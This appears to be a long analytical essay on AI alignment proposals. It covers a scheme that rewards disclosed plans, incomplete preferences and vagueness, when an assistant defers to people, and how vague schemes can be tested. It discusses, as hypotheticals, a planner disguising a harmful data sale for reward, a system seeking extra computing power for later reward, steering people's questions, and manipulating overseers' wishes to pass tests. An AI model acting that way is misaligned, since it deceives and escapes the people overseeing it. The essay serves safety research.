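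A plan that experts rate highly may still work poorly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas written by either experts or a language model. Before the work, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 6.00 for effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.83. Afterwards the averages were 4.13 and 4.78, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The final difference wasn't statistically significant, but the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas. The system had automatically ranked 4,000 candidate ideas per topic. If the ranking favoured the same superficial qualities as the reviewers, inflated estimates may explain part of the drop. A system trained on the first set of scores would have learned to write ideas that impress reviewers, with little pressure to make them work.

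### Curated transparent decisions

In a short LessWrong post, *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, Gregory (2023) proposes rewarding an AI system's plans whether or not anyone carries them out, so that the system has no reason to hide what it intends. The system writes a reasoning graph that links facts and inferences to suggested actions. At first, trainers would score the graph only on its factual accuracy, logic and completeness, and would not penalize it even if it recommended killing all humans. In a later reply, Gregory says that the system would earn reward for plans with high utility, however unlikely people were to act on them.

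Other components then add the expected consequences of each action to the graph, or a warning where these are unknown. They check that every step follows logically and remove any steps that are not "aligned". Ordinary software turns the remaining steps into actions, such as operating a device or asking researchers to run an experiment.

Suppose the clinic's planner finds plan S, which pays for new software by secretly selling patient data, and a program that ignores privacy gives it a utility of 90. If reward depended on results, the planner would earn 64 for describing the sale openly, because the clinic would refuse plan S and carry out plan B instead. If disguising the sale succeeded 80% of the time and earned nothing otherwise, it would earn 72 on average, so the planner would learn to disguise it. Gregory's scheme is meant to remove this incentive. The planner earns 90 for describing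 the sale in full, and leaving it out can only lose marks for completeness.

This encourages the planner to be open about a harmful plan but not to look for a harmless one. It also favours plans with inflated estimates, and if a plan is never carried out, there is no result to correct its estimate.

Gregory concedes two more serious failures. A system good enough at finding high-scoring plans may produce only plans too dangerous to use, which would make it "a very expensive rock", in the words of a forum moderator, Raemon. If people responded by asking only safe questions, the system might try to get them to ask questions with more rewarding answers, or try to bring about the dangerous events itself so that its plans could rely on them.

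The system might also fail by accepting a low score now to get higher ones later. Suppose the planner expects ten more questions after the current one and can score 90 on each of the eleven by being open, for a total of 11 × 90 = 990. If it instead submits a disguised plan that scores only 60 but wins it enough computing power to raise each later score to 120, its total is 60 + 10 × 120 = 1,260. Gregory suggests that the system could claim the benefit of extra resources just by describing a plan to get them, but the description earns a reward only once, while the computing power raises every later score. In this example, the open plan would need to score 360 on the current question to match the disguised plan's total.

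MONA suggests a remedy that the post doesn't consider. If training updated the system for each plan using only that plan's score, it wouldn't reward the system for gaining resources that raise later scores, or for steering people towards questions that earn higher scores. The planner might still produce only unusable plans.

### The ladder of plans

To get at least one usable plan, Gregory suggests rewarding the system for a series of plans, each with half the utility of the one before, down to some minimum. In the example, a plan that kills everyone has a utility of 100, one that kills a few people has 50, and one that kills nobody has 25. The system receives a reward of 300, and people carry out the harmless plan. The three utilities add up to 175, so the simplest rule that gives 300 is to award the highest utility once for each plan. With a highest utility of T and a minimum of 25, the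 reward is T × (1 + log₂(T/25)), provided T is 25 times a power of 2.

| Plans | Reward |
|---|---|
| 25 | 25 |
| 50, 25 | 100 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 300 |
| 200, 100, 50, 25 | 800 |
| 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 | 2,000 |

Adding the harmless plan to the other two raises the reward from 200 to 300, as intended. But doubling the top score from 100 to 200 raises the reward by another 500, because the system earns more reward per plan and can also add a plan. If it were rewarded only for its best plan, the same doubling would add 100. The ladder therefore strengthens the incentive to produce drastic plans, which people must reject. The plan that people carry out stays at 25 however capable the system becomes, even though the clinic could do better with plan B. Gregory later added that the ladder would probably make the system "very underpowered".

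With an arbitrary zero point, "half the utility" also has no fixed meaning. Adding 100 to every utility changes the ratios between them, so the three plans no longer form a ladder. A designer could fix the zero at "nothing changes", but a low score still wouldn't make a plan safe. For example, a plan that gives the clinic a result worth 79 with probability 0.95, and otherwise destroys the records, has an expected utility of about 25.

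Gregory's other idea is to ask the system for a plan without safety constraints, then for one with them, and reward both answers. Gregory doubts this too, because the system could earn both rewards by writing a second plan that sounds safe but has the same dangerous result.

### Who checks the plans

All these versions rely on a component that recognises unsafe plans. A commenter called noggin-scratcher objected that if a scheme includes an AI that can reliably check whether actions are aligned, specifying that AI becomes nearly the whole problem. Gregory replied that the post was meant to get the system to produce something people can verify, and to stop training from pushing its failures towards the most extreme outcomes, not to solve alignment. Gregory added that verification is a problem in itself, but can't start until there is something to verify.

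The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A checker will find the sale of patient data more easily if the plan mentions it. But checking each step separately is not enough, because harm often comes from a combination of steps. In the version of plan C whose installer always erases the records, a checker might remove the copying step because it sends patient data to another server. Every remaining step would have passed the check, but the clinic would install the software without a copy of the records, an outcome worth −1000. The checker therefore has to judge whole plans, including those it has edited, which requires much of the utility function that the scheme was supposed to do without. Gregory deliberately leaves both "utility" and "alignment" undefined, so it is also unclear what a test of the scheme would have to measure.

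## Vague utilities and incomplete preferences

Unlike Gregory, the clinic's manager has tried to define "utility", but can only place the loss of all the patient records between −1000 and −400, and further thought doesn't narrow the range. A planner could treat the range as missing information and look for the true number. Or it could treat the range as a gap in the manager's preferences, in which case there may be no true number and no answer to whether plan B or plan C is better.

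### Vagueness and its neighbours

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003) gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people fall in between because usage doesn't set an exact number of hairs. "Losing the patient records" is vague in the same way. Losing all of them counts and losing one does not, but no exact number marks the boundary.

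Ambiguity is easier to resolve than vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. A manager who asks for "secure" records may mean safe from thieves or safe from hardware failure, and the planner can ask which. Uncertainty is ignorance of a fact. For example, the planner doesn't know whether the installer will erase the records, but it could find out by testing the installer on a copy.

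Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may know all the facts, understand every word and still have no preference. Vagueness can cause incomparability, because if a loss has no exact value, there may be no answer to whether plan C is worth the risk. But it can also arise when freedom and security each have an exact score, if the person has no rate of exchange between them.

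### Three accounts of vagueness

Theories of vagueness have to deal with the sorites paradox, which *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) illustrates with a heap. A million grains make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so a single grain must be a heap too.

The manager faces the same paradox. Given a choice between a guaranteed 70 and a gamble that pays 100 unless the records are lost, the manager clearly takes the gamble when the risk of loss is 2.7% and clearly refuses it when the risk is 6.1%. But if an increase of 0.01 percentage points never makes a difference, then the risk can rise from 2.7% to 6.1% in 340 such steps, and the manager ought to take the gamble at 6.1% too.

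Epistemicists hold that one of the steps crosses an exact limit, though nobody knows which. On this view the loss has a true utility, say −480. The planner should give each candidate value a probability, maximise the probability-weighted average utility, and ask questions when the benefit of the answers outweighs the burden of asking.

Supervaluationists hold that a vague concept has many admissible sharpenings, which are exact definitions that fit the way people use it. A statement is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. "Some step crosses the manager's limit" is therefore true, because on every sharpening some step crosses it. But the sharpenings differ on which step that is, so it isn't true of any particular step that it crosses the limit. A planner that follows this view uses a set of utility functions, one for each sharpening,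 instead of a single function.

The third account uses degrees of truth. In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel wrote that questions about whether something is a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and proposed a smooth curve in place of a boundary, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Borel's curve used probabilities, which fuzzy logic later replaced with degrees of truth. On this account, each of the 340 steps is almost completely true, and the small shortfalls in truth add up.

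If every value from −1000 to −400 counts equally, "plan B is better than plan C" is true to degree 0.78, because B is better at 470 of the 600 points in the range. This degree of truth behaves differently from a probability. Fuzzy logic usually gives "P and Q" the lower of the two degrees, so "B is better than C, and C is better than B" is true to degree 0.22, even though it is a contradiction and has probability 0. An inquiry also can't raise the 0.78 to 1, so a planner that treats it as a degree of truth has no reason to ask the manager anything.

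All three accounts rely on exact values that look arbitrary. The epistemicist posits a hidden number, the degree theorist assigns 0.78 rather than 0.77, and the supervaluationist uses a range with exact ends. A manager who can't choose between −500 and −600 is unlikely to be sure that the range stops at −400 rather than −440. Where it stops doesn't affect the comparison of plans B and C, which tie at −530, well inside the range, but it can affect comparisons with a tie point near the end of the range.

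### What AI designers assume

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers adopt accounts of vagueness without examining them. The three schools they describe only partly match the accounts above.

They associate epistemicism with preference learning. Stuart Russell, for instance, proposes that a machine should pursue only human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from human behaviour. This assumes there are definite preferences to learn. In their work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues similarly assume that a person with enough time could finish specifying a reward function.

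Another school holds that the world itself lacks these boundaries, so no amount of information would supply them. Dobbe and colleagues link this school to critics who hold that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and who typically refuse systems such as facial recognition altogether. The last school holds that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions of "fair" and tools to measure each.

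They find all three responses incomplete. Preference learning fails where behaviour is hard to observe. Refusal doesn't describe a better system, and a collection of definitions leaves the choice among them to somebody else. They propose instead that developers deliberate with the people a system affects and treat dissent as a sign that the specification needs to change.

The links are weaker than the paper suggests, because a developer can train a single reward function as a convenient approximation without believing that exact preferences exist. But the system will still behave as if they did. If it scores plan B at 64 and plan C at 62.3, it picks B every time, and no one could tell from those scores that the manager had no preference between the two plans.

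### Preferences as a set of utility functions

The formal treatment drops the completeness axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed the first systematic theory of expected utility without the axiom, which Aumann found hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

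Aumann looked for a single function that gives a higher number to whichever option is better. For the clinic, a function that values the loss at −700 would do. It scores the plans at 64 for B, 62.3 for C and 54 for A, and so correctly puts A below the other two. But it also puts B above C, which is a preference the manager doesn't have. Later theorists therefore turned to a set of functions, U:

x is at least as good as y if and only if EUᵤ(x) ≥ EUᵤ(y) for every u in U

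where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. One option is better than another if it scores at least as high under every function and strictly higher under at least one.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that the standard axioms guarantee such a set even without completeness, provided the outcomes meet a technical condition that any finite list satisfies. McCarthy and colleagues showed that the usual continuity axiom is not always enough when the space of prospects has uncountably many dimensions.

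In the clinic, let d be the utility of losing the records, which can be anywhere from −1000 to −400. Plan C scores 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × d, which ranges from 59.3 to 65.3. Plan A always scores 54, so it ranks below both other plans under every function. Plan B scores 64, which is higher than C's score only when d is below −530. The manager therefore ranks neither B nor C above the other.

The planner has to check only the two ends of the range. Each score changes linearly with d, so a plan that wins at both −1000 and −400 wins everywhere in between. The planner can also use any zero and unit for each function, because it compares plans only within a function. With averaging, these choices can change the result, as in the earlier example, where rescaling the manager's two candidate functions reversed the order of B and C.

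The set has more than one interpretation. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes it as unanimity among several complete rankings, as if the manager, a patient and the vendor all had to agree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish people who are undecided from people whose complete preferences an observer only partly knows. The same set can represent both, so the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute between epistemicists and supervaluationists.

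Beliefs can also be imprecise. If the chance of disaster is between 0.5% and 1%, plan C's score is between 59.3 and 67.65. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* explains that a set of pairs then represents the preferences, each pair containing a probability function and a utility function, and that such sets are harder to analyse because they can have gaps.

### The small-improvement argument

Plans B and C are not tied, because any improvement to one of them, however small, would break a tie. Suppose a better contractor raises plan B's score from 64 to 65, and call the result B+. Plan C still beats B+ when d is above −430, so the manager still has no ranking.

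Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that incomparability exists, without assuming a set of functions at the start:

1. Plan B is not better than plan C.
2. Plan C is not better than plan B.
3. B+ is better than plan B.
4. B+ is not better than plan C.
5. If two plans are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

If B and C were equally good, premises 3 and 5 would make B+ better than C, which contradicts premise 4. So B and C are not equally good, and by premises 1 and 2 neither is better than the other. In the clinic's arithmetic, the range of d guarantees these premises, but for a real manager, premises 1, 2 and 4 depend on the manager's own judgement.

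The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the conclusion but holds that such options can still be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. In a passage that Dobbe and colleagues quote, options on a par are "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind, and the choice between them may matter a great deal, whereas a tie would be a reason to toss a coin.

The philosopher John Broome treats such cases as vagueness. On every way of making "better" precise, B is better, C is better, or they tie exactly. It is therefore true that one of these three ordinary relations holds between the plans, but indeterminate which one. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are then neither true nor false, so the argument does not support a fourth relation.

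An epistemicist objects that the manager has confused "I can't tell" with "neither is better". If the loss is really worth −480, plan C scores 64.5, which is more than B but less than B+. The small improvement would then have reversed the ranking without the manager noticing. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two large jars contains more coins still can't tell after one coin is added to the first, even though each jar contains an exact number of coins.

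The jars show that the argument cannot prove a gap on its own, because a small improvement can also leave ordinary ignorance unresolved. But the comparison is less convincing as an account of preferences. Counting the coins would settle which jar holds more, but it is hard to say what would make −480 correct if the manager's choices, reasons and considered reflections all fit −500 equally well.

### Choosing between unranked plans

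The clinic still has to install something. The table gives each plan's score at both ends of the range, its worst score, and its greatest regret, which is the most it could score below the best plan.

| Plan | Score if the loss is −1000 | Score if the loss is −400 | Worst score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 54 | 54 | 11.3 |
| B | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1.3 |
| C | 59.3 | 65.3 | 59.3 | 4.7 |

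The most permissive rule excludes only plans that some other plan beats under every function. It rules out A and allows B or C. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also describes a stricter rule that allows only plans that come first under at least one function. The two rules would disagree about a plan F, a version of the ready-made product that is worth 68 if it works and has a 0.75% chance of destroying the records. F scores about 60 at one end of the range and 64.5 at the other. Neither B nor C beats it at both ends, so the permissive rule allows it. But for every value of d at least one of them scores higher, so the stricter rule excludes it. The stricter rule seems preferable here, since no opinion about the loss would make F the right choice.

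Both rules keep B and C as options. To choose between them, a planner could take the plan with the highest worst-case score or the one with the smallest maximum regret. Here B meets both criteria. The two criteria would lead to different choices if the manager's range ran from −600 to −100. Plan C would then score between 63.3 and 68.3, so B would still have the higher worst-case score, but its maximum regret would be 4.3, compared with 0.7 for C.

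Unlike the permissive rules, the worst-case and regret rules depend on how a programmer scales the functions. If each function runs from 0 for losing the records to 100 for a successful new system, plan B's worst score is 92.8 and plan C's is 93.06. The worst-case rule now picks C, even though the manager's preferences haven't changed. Regret depends on each function's units but not on where it puts its zero. Stretching the −400 function by more than about 3.6 times relative to the other would give C the smaller regret.

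Another odd property of regret is that adding a plan can change the choice even when the rule rejects the added plan. Suppose plan G is added, which is worth 85 with probability 0.97 and otherwise destroys the records. It scores 52.45 at one end of the range and 70.45 at the other. The greatest regrets become 6.45 for B, 5.15 for C and 11.55 for G, so the rule rejects G but switches from B to C.

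The worst-case rule is appealing for a decision that could destroy the records. On the original scale, though, it amounts to setting the loss at −1000 and ignoring the rest of the range. The manager could have done that at the start, which would have given them complete preferences.

Even the unanimity rule has a puzzling consequence when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which plan the clinic adopts. Under one arrangement, heads means B and tails means C. A second arrangement swaps them and adds 1 point to either result. The second scores 1 point more on average under every function, so under the rule the manager should prefer it. But however the coin lands, the manager doesn't prefer the second arrangement's result to the first's. Heads gives C plus a point instead of B, and tails gives B plus a point instead of C. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, and they disagree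 about whether it is rational to prefer the second arrangement.

### Losing through a series of swaps

A familiar objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out through a series of permitted choices. Suppose the clinic has signed up for B+, at 65. A vendor offers to exchange it for plan C, and the agent may accept because C is not worse than B+. A second vendor then offers to exchange C for the original plan B, which the agent may also accept because B is not worse than C. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with B, at 64, which is one point lower than B+ under every function.

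This is weaker than the money-pump argument against intransitive preferences, because this agent is allowed to swap but could just as well have kept B+.

The agent can rule out the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. After exchanging B+ for C, it refuses B. This requires memory, because an agent that started with C could accept the same offer. As with the copied patient records in the earlier example, a reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce the right behaviour unless the agent's observations include the earlier offer.

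The rule protects the agent from losing, but the agent's choices can then reflect preferences that the manager never had, depending on the order of the offers. Giving up B+ for C makes sense only if the loss is worth more than −430, and for all such values C also beats B. The agent therefore chooses as if it had settled on, say, −415 all along. If the offers had come in a different order, it might have chosen as if it had settled on −700.

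Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rational agents need not have complete preferences, and that designers can build useful systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task. The swaps support the first conclusion, since a simple rule prevents the loss, but they don't show that incomplete preferences are an advantage.

### When people have to choose

Benavoli and colleagues argue that they are, at least for an AI assistant that learns what a person wants. The assistant can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the proposal or switches the assistant off.

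Suppose the clinic plans to carry out B and the assistant proposes C instead. If the assistant thinks −1000 and −400 are equally likely and the manager knows which is right, deferring beats keeping B by 0.65, the value of asking calculated earlier. If instead the assistant is certain that the loss is worth −1000, and the manager makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 59.3 = 63.53. Keeping B is worth 64, so the assistant does better by not asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best action when the person makes mistakes and the assistant has no uncertainty about what the person wants. In 1,000 simulations, assistants that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

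It therefore matters whether a person's inconsistent choices are mistakes. Developers usually require raters to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utility functions and no settled way to combine them. When forced to choose, the person weights the functions by w and 1 − w, and w varies a little between occasions.

In the clinic, B leads C by 4.7 points if the loss is worth −1000 and trails by 1.3 if it is worth −400. With weight w on the first function, the overall difference is

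4.7w − 1.3(1 − w) = 6w − 1.3

so the manager picks B whenever w is above about 0.22. If w is roughly normal with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the manager picks B about 80% of the time and C about 20%. Between A and B, however, the manager always picks B, since it leads by 10 points whatever the weight. A program that assumes a single utility function will conclude that the manager makes mistakes on 20% of close decisions. In fact, the manager's preferences never changed. There was no preference between B and C to report, and the question did not allow that answer.

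The remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to learn several utility functions from the choices they do make. The paper proves that no alternative then dominates deferring to a person who makes no mistakes. This doesn't guarantee that the assistant will defer, because an undominated action need not be the one it takes. If the person does make mistakes, some alternative always dominates deferring when the assistant has no uncertainty. When the assistant is uncertain, whether any alternative dominates deferring depends on the case.

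The paper goes too far when it calls current alignment methods "flawed from the start". The worrying result requires both forced choices and an assistant with no uncertainty. An assistant that mistakes a missing preference for an error may still defer if it remains unsure what the manager wants. The argument does show that forced choices lose information that nobody can confidently recover afterwards, since a real mistake and a missing preference can leave the same record. This matters in practice. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed language models to answer "equal" or "it depends", the apparent ranking of the models' values changed considerably.

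Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a way to learn from raters' judgments that two options are incomparable. Raters can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. Developers who collect "incomparable" answers commonly discard them, but these answers show where two objectives conflict.

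Their model extends Bradley–Terry. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between two options on two objectives. Each possible answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

where α, β and γ describe the rater's habits. The last score grows as the two objectives pull further apart. If the manager's two utility functions serve as the objectives, with α and γ at 1 and β at 0, then comparing B with C gives differences of 4.7 and −1.3. The model predicts "incomparable" 89% of the time and "B is better" 7%. For B against A, both differences are 10, and it predicts "B is better" almost every time.

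Letting raters answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the right behaviour in extreme cases has a convex training loss, so a program that improves its estimates step by step can get stuck on a poor estimate. The designer also has to know in advance how many objectives there are. And a rater may say "incomparable" for reasons other than a conflict of values, such as a badly worded question or two options too similar to tell apart. A program that took the answer at face value would wrongly infer a conflict.

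### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives an ethical reason to avoid a single utility function. Philosophers have proved that some plausible ethical principles can't all be satisfied if every pair of outcomes must be ranked. Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates medical resources, shouldn't hide this conflict by taking one side.

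One of the proofs, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. The first three apply in turn to a population of very happy people. Under the first, making these people happier and adding many people with lives barely worth living doesn't make things worse. Under the second, sharing welfare equally at a low level across this larger population is at least as good again. Under the third, raising everyone's welfare slightly is better. Together, these steps imply that a huge population with barely good lives is better than the original one. But under the fourth principle, some very happy population is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, so the four principles together rank the populations in a cycle.

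Leaving some pairs unranked breaks the cycle, but at least two of the four steps must be unranked. If three held, transitivity would rank the remaining pair in the forbidden direction.

Eckersley's other approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1. With n principles, at least one is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more. For Arrhenius's four principles, that probability is at least 25%, however the designer assigns probabilities to the rankings.

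Eckersley also distinguishes being torn between options from being ignorant or indifferent. Most learning systems can interpret a refusal to choose only as ignorance or indifference. The earlier sections suggest a rough test: a small improvement to one option settles the choice if the person is indifferent, and new information can remove ignorance. If neither helps, the person is probably torn, though undetected ignorance is still possible.

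An agent torn between options might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice, and in the clinic it has a value of 0, lower than any of the three plans.

With probabilities, the agent can follow a more definite rule. It acts if the plan most likely to be best leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks. If all values of d are equally likely, plan B has a 78% chance of being best and plan C 22%, a lead of 56 percentage points. The agent therefore carries out B if the required margin is 50 percentage points, but asks the manager if it is 60. The rule depends only on how likely each plan is to be best, so it doesn't account for the fact that wrongly choosing C could lose 4.7 points, while wrongly choosing B could lose only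 1.3.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of goals. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the second depends heavily on how the agent handles its uncertainty. If it averages its candidate utility functions, it has a single function that ranks every pair of outcomes, and it will pursue it as single-mindedly as an agent that had never been uncertain. It might still wait for more information about what people want, but only while it expects the information to be worth the delay.

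## Can a scheme with vague terms be tested?

Curated transparent decisions, the scheme in which an AI system earns reward for its plans whether or not anyone carries them out, relies on two words that Gregory left undefined on purpose. A critic could argue from this that nobody can test it:

1. A scheme is testable only if some possible result would count against it.
2. If "utility" and "aligned" have no fixed meaning, a supporter can read any result as success.
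3. So nobody can test the scheme until someone defines them.

The first premise goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is incompatible with some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts two of his examples. Einstein's theory of relativity predicted that massive bodies deflect light, and it would have failed if astronomers had found no deflection. Psychoanalysis, in Popper's view, could explain any human behaviour, so no behaviour could count against it.

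A scheme is a design, so it can't be true or false, but a developer can test claims about what will happen if somebody builds it, such as "the system will describe its plans openly". A vague word may make some of these claims untestable and leave others unaffected.

### Blank terms and blurred terms

The second premise is true of a blank term, meaning one where nothing yet determines what it covers. A supporter of Gregory's system could defend a proposal to sell patient data by saying that "utility" meant revenue, and then defend an unprofitable proposal by saying that it meant patients' welfare.

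The premise is false for terms that have clear cases as well as borderline ones. The clinic's manager can't put an exact number on losing the patient records, but no reasonable reading of the manager's wishes makes that loss a success. Popper thought scientific terms are generally like this. In a passage reprinted in *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006), he points out that nobody has settled how high a hill of sand must be to count as a sand-dune. Geologists phrase their claims so that the doubtful cases don't matter. When they need more precision, they can write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". *Unended Quest* adds that more precision is worth having when it serves a definite purpose, usually making a claim easier to test.

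A vague term can still cause trouble if people settle its meaning after they have seen the result. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if nobody recorded the intention beforehand, almost any harm can later count as "unintended", and "misaligned" becomes a label for whatever went wrong. In one example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers eventually did severe harm, that system would count as misaligned under a purely backward-looking standard, even though it did what its users wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann recommends the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

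Popper also required that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". But criteria can be fixed without being exact. The manager can write "between −1000 and −400" before seeing any plan, and nobody can then excuse a bad plan by changing the loss to −50. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that nobody can test the scheme until someone sets limits on what its terms can mean.

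"Aligned" also leaves open whose wishes count. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* lists individual users, shareholders, a democratic majority and the developers as candidates, and notes that their wishes conflict. A tester can remove this ambiguity by naming the person or group whose wishes count. The essay also compares alignment to a marriage, which people maintain rather than solve. A commenter replied that a system that could keep up the maintenance would count as a solution. For a tester, the comparison is mainly a reason to repeat the tests.

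Testing is harder when a system can change the wishes it is supposed to serve. Großmann calls this performative target shift. A planner could pass its test by persuading the manager that patient records don't matter much. A tester can prevent this by judging the planner against the range the manager wrote down at the start, but if the manager then changes their mind for good reasons, the planner will be marked down for following the new wishes.

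### Verdicts that hold on every sharpening

The supervaluationist account of vagueness, which Kit Fine defends in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, suggests a rule for testing claims with vague terms. A result counts against a claim if it contradicts the claim on every admissible way of making the terms precise, and supports the claim if it agrees with the claim on all of them. If it contradicts the claim on some and agrees on others, the result is inconclusive.

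If the clinic's planner chooses plan A, that counts against the claim that it picks the best available plan, because A scores below plan B wherever the loss falls in the manager's range. Choosing B over C counts neither for nor against the claim, because those two plans tie at −530, which is inside the range.

A planner that values the outcomes correctly may also pick A because it has misjudged the chance that B will succeed. To test only the planner's values, the tester should give it the probabilities.

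Several choices together can show that a planner made a mistake, even when each choice is acceptable alone. Suppose the planner picks plan C over B at a 1% risk of losing the records, which is right if the loss is valued above −530. Later it picks B over a version of C with a 0.8% risk, which is right if the loss is valued below −680. Both numbers are in the manager's range, so either choice is acceptable alone. But the planner has accepted the larger risk and refused the smaller one for the same gain, so at least one choice was wrong whatever the value of the loss. If it had made the opposite choice both times, its two plans would have scored between 0.94 and 2.14 points more in total.

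Statisticians already have a working test of this kind. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. One classifier may be more accurate and another easier to interpret, and their order may change from one data set to the next. The user states which results are better than which and, where possible, which differences are larger. The method then considers every utility function that fits those statements, rather than merging the qualities into one score. It ranks one classifier above another only if the first has at least as high an average utility under all of these functions, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. To check whether a lead could be due to the particular data sets in the sample, the method shuffles the results at random and counts how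 often a lead that large appears.

The clinic could compare two planners in the same way. Apart from any loss of records, planner X's plans are worth 60 on average and planner Y's 63. X's plans lose the records 0.2% of the time and Y's 1%. If the loss is worth −1000, X scores 58 and Y scores 53. If it is worth −400, X scores 59.2 and Y scores 59. X is therefore better throughout the range, and the clinic can conclude this without choosing an exact value for the loss. At −400, though, X leads by only 0.2, and it would take a great many decisions to show that the lead wasn't luck.

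### How vagueness shrinks the testable region

As the range widens, fewer results are conclusive. The table shows this for a choice between plan B and versions of plan C that differ in their risk of losing the records, with the other utilities held fixed.

| Range for the loss | Choosing B counts against the planner if C's risk is below | Choosing C counts against the planner if C's risk is above |
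|---|---|---|
| −600 to −500 | 0.90% | 1.05% |
| −1000 to −400 | 0.56% | 1.28% |
| −2000 to −100 | 0.29% | 3.53% |
| Any number at all | Never | Never |

With the manager's range, a tester learns nothing from choices where the risk is between 0.56% and 1.28%. In the last row, where the term is blank, the critic's second premise holds for every choice that might lose the records. Jansen and colleagues' method has the same trade-off. The user can exclude utility functions that give almost no weight to a stated preference, and the method ranks more pairs as the user excludes more of these functions.

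Even very loose utilities allow some tests. Suppose a project will either finish or stall, and the tester knows only that finishing is better. A planner that prefers a 50% chance of finishing to a 60% chance makes a mistake.

A deeper difficulty is that the range has no exact ends. If the planner picks plan C at a risk of 1.2%, the choice counts against it when the range stops at −440 but is inconclusive when the range stops at −400. Philosophers call this lack of exact ends higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is the borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning.

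A tester can avoid this problem by using a range that is clearly too wide. A choice that is wrong for every value from −2000 to −100 is also wrong for every value in any range within that one, so the tester doesn't need to know where the proper range ends. The wide range gives fewer verdicts, as the table shows. Its ends are arbitrary too, but this matters little if the test cases are well away from them. For example, a plan with a 10% risk of losing the records is wrong on any of these ranges.

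Somebody has to decide borderline cases. Popper compared the acceptance of an observation in science to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn. A clinic that stipulates −400 in advance does much the same. If the test result would change at −440, the tester should report that too.

### Testing curated transparent decisions

Gregory left the two terms vague to keep the discussion on whether the scheme encourages openness. This works for some of the scheme's claims, because a tester can replace "utility" with a stand-in, such as a program that scores each plan by how much money it would make, and see how the system behaves.

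| Claim | What the tester needs | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| The system discloses its highest-scoring plans | A stand-in utility | Whether it does so for that utility |
| It discloses more than a system rewarded for results | The same stand-in for both systems | Whether the scheme makes a difference |
| The checker removes unaligned steps | Steps that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless | Errors on clear cases only |
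| The surviving plans are good | The utility function that people actually care about | Clear failures, but not general success |

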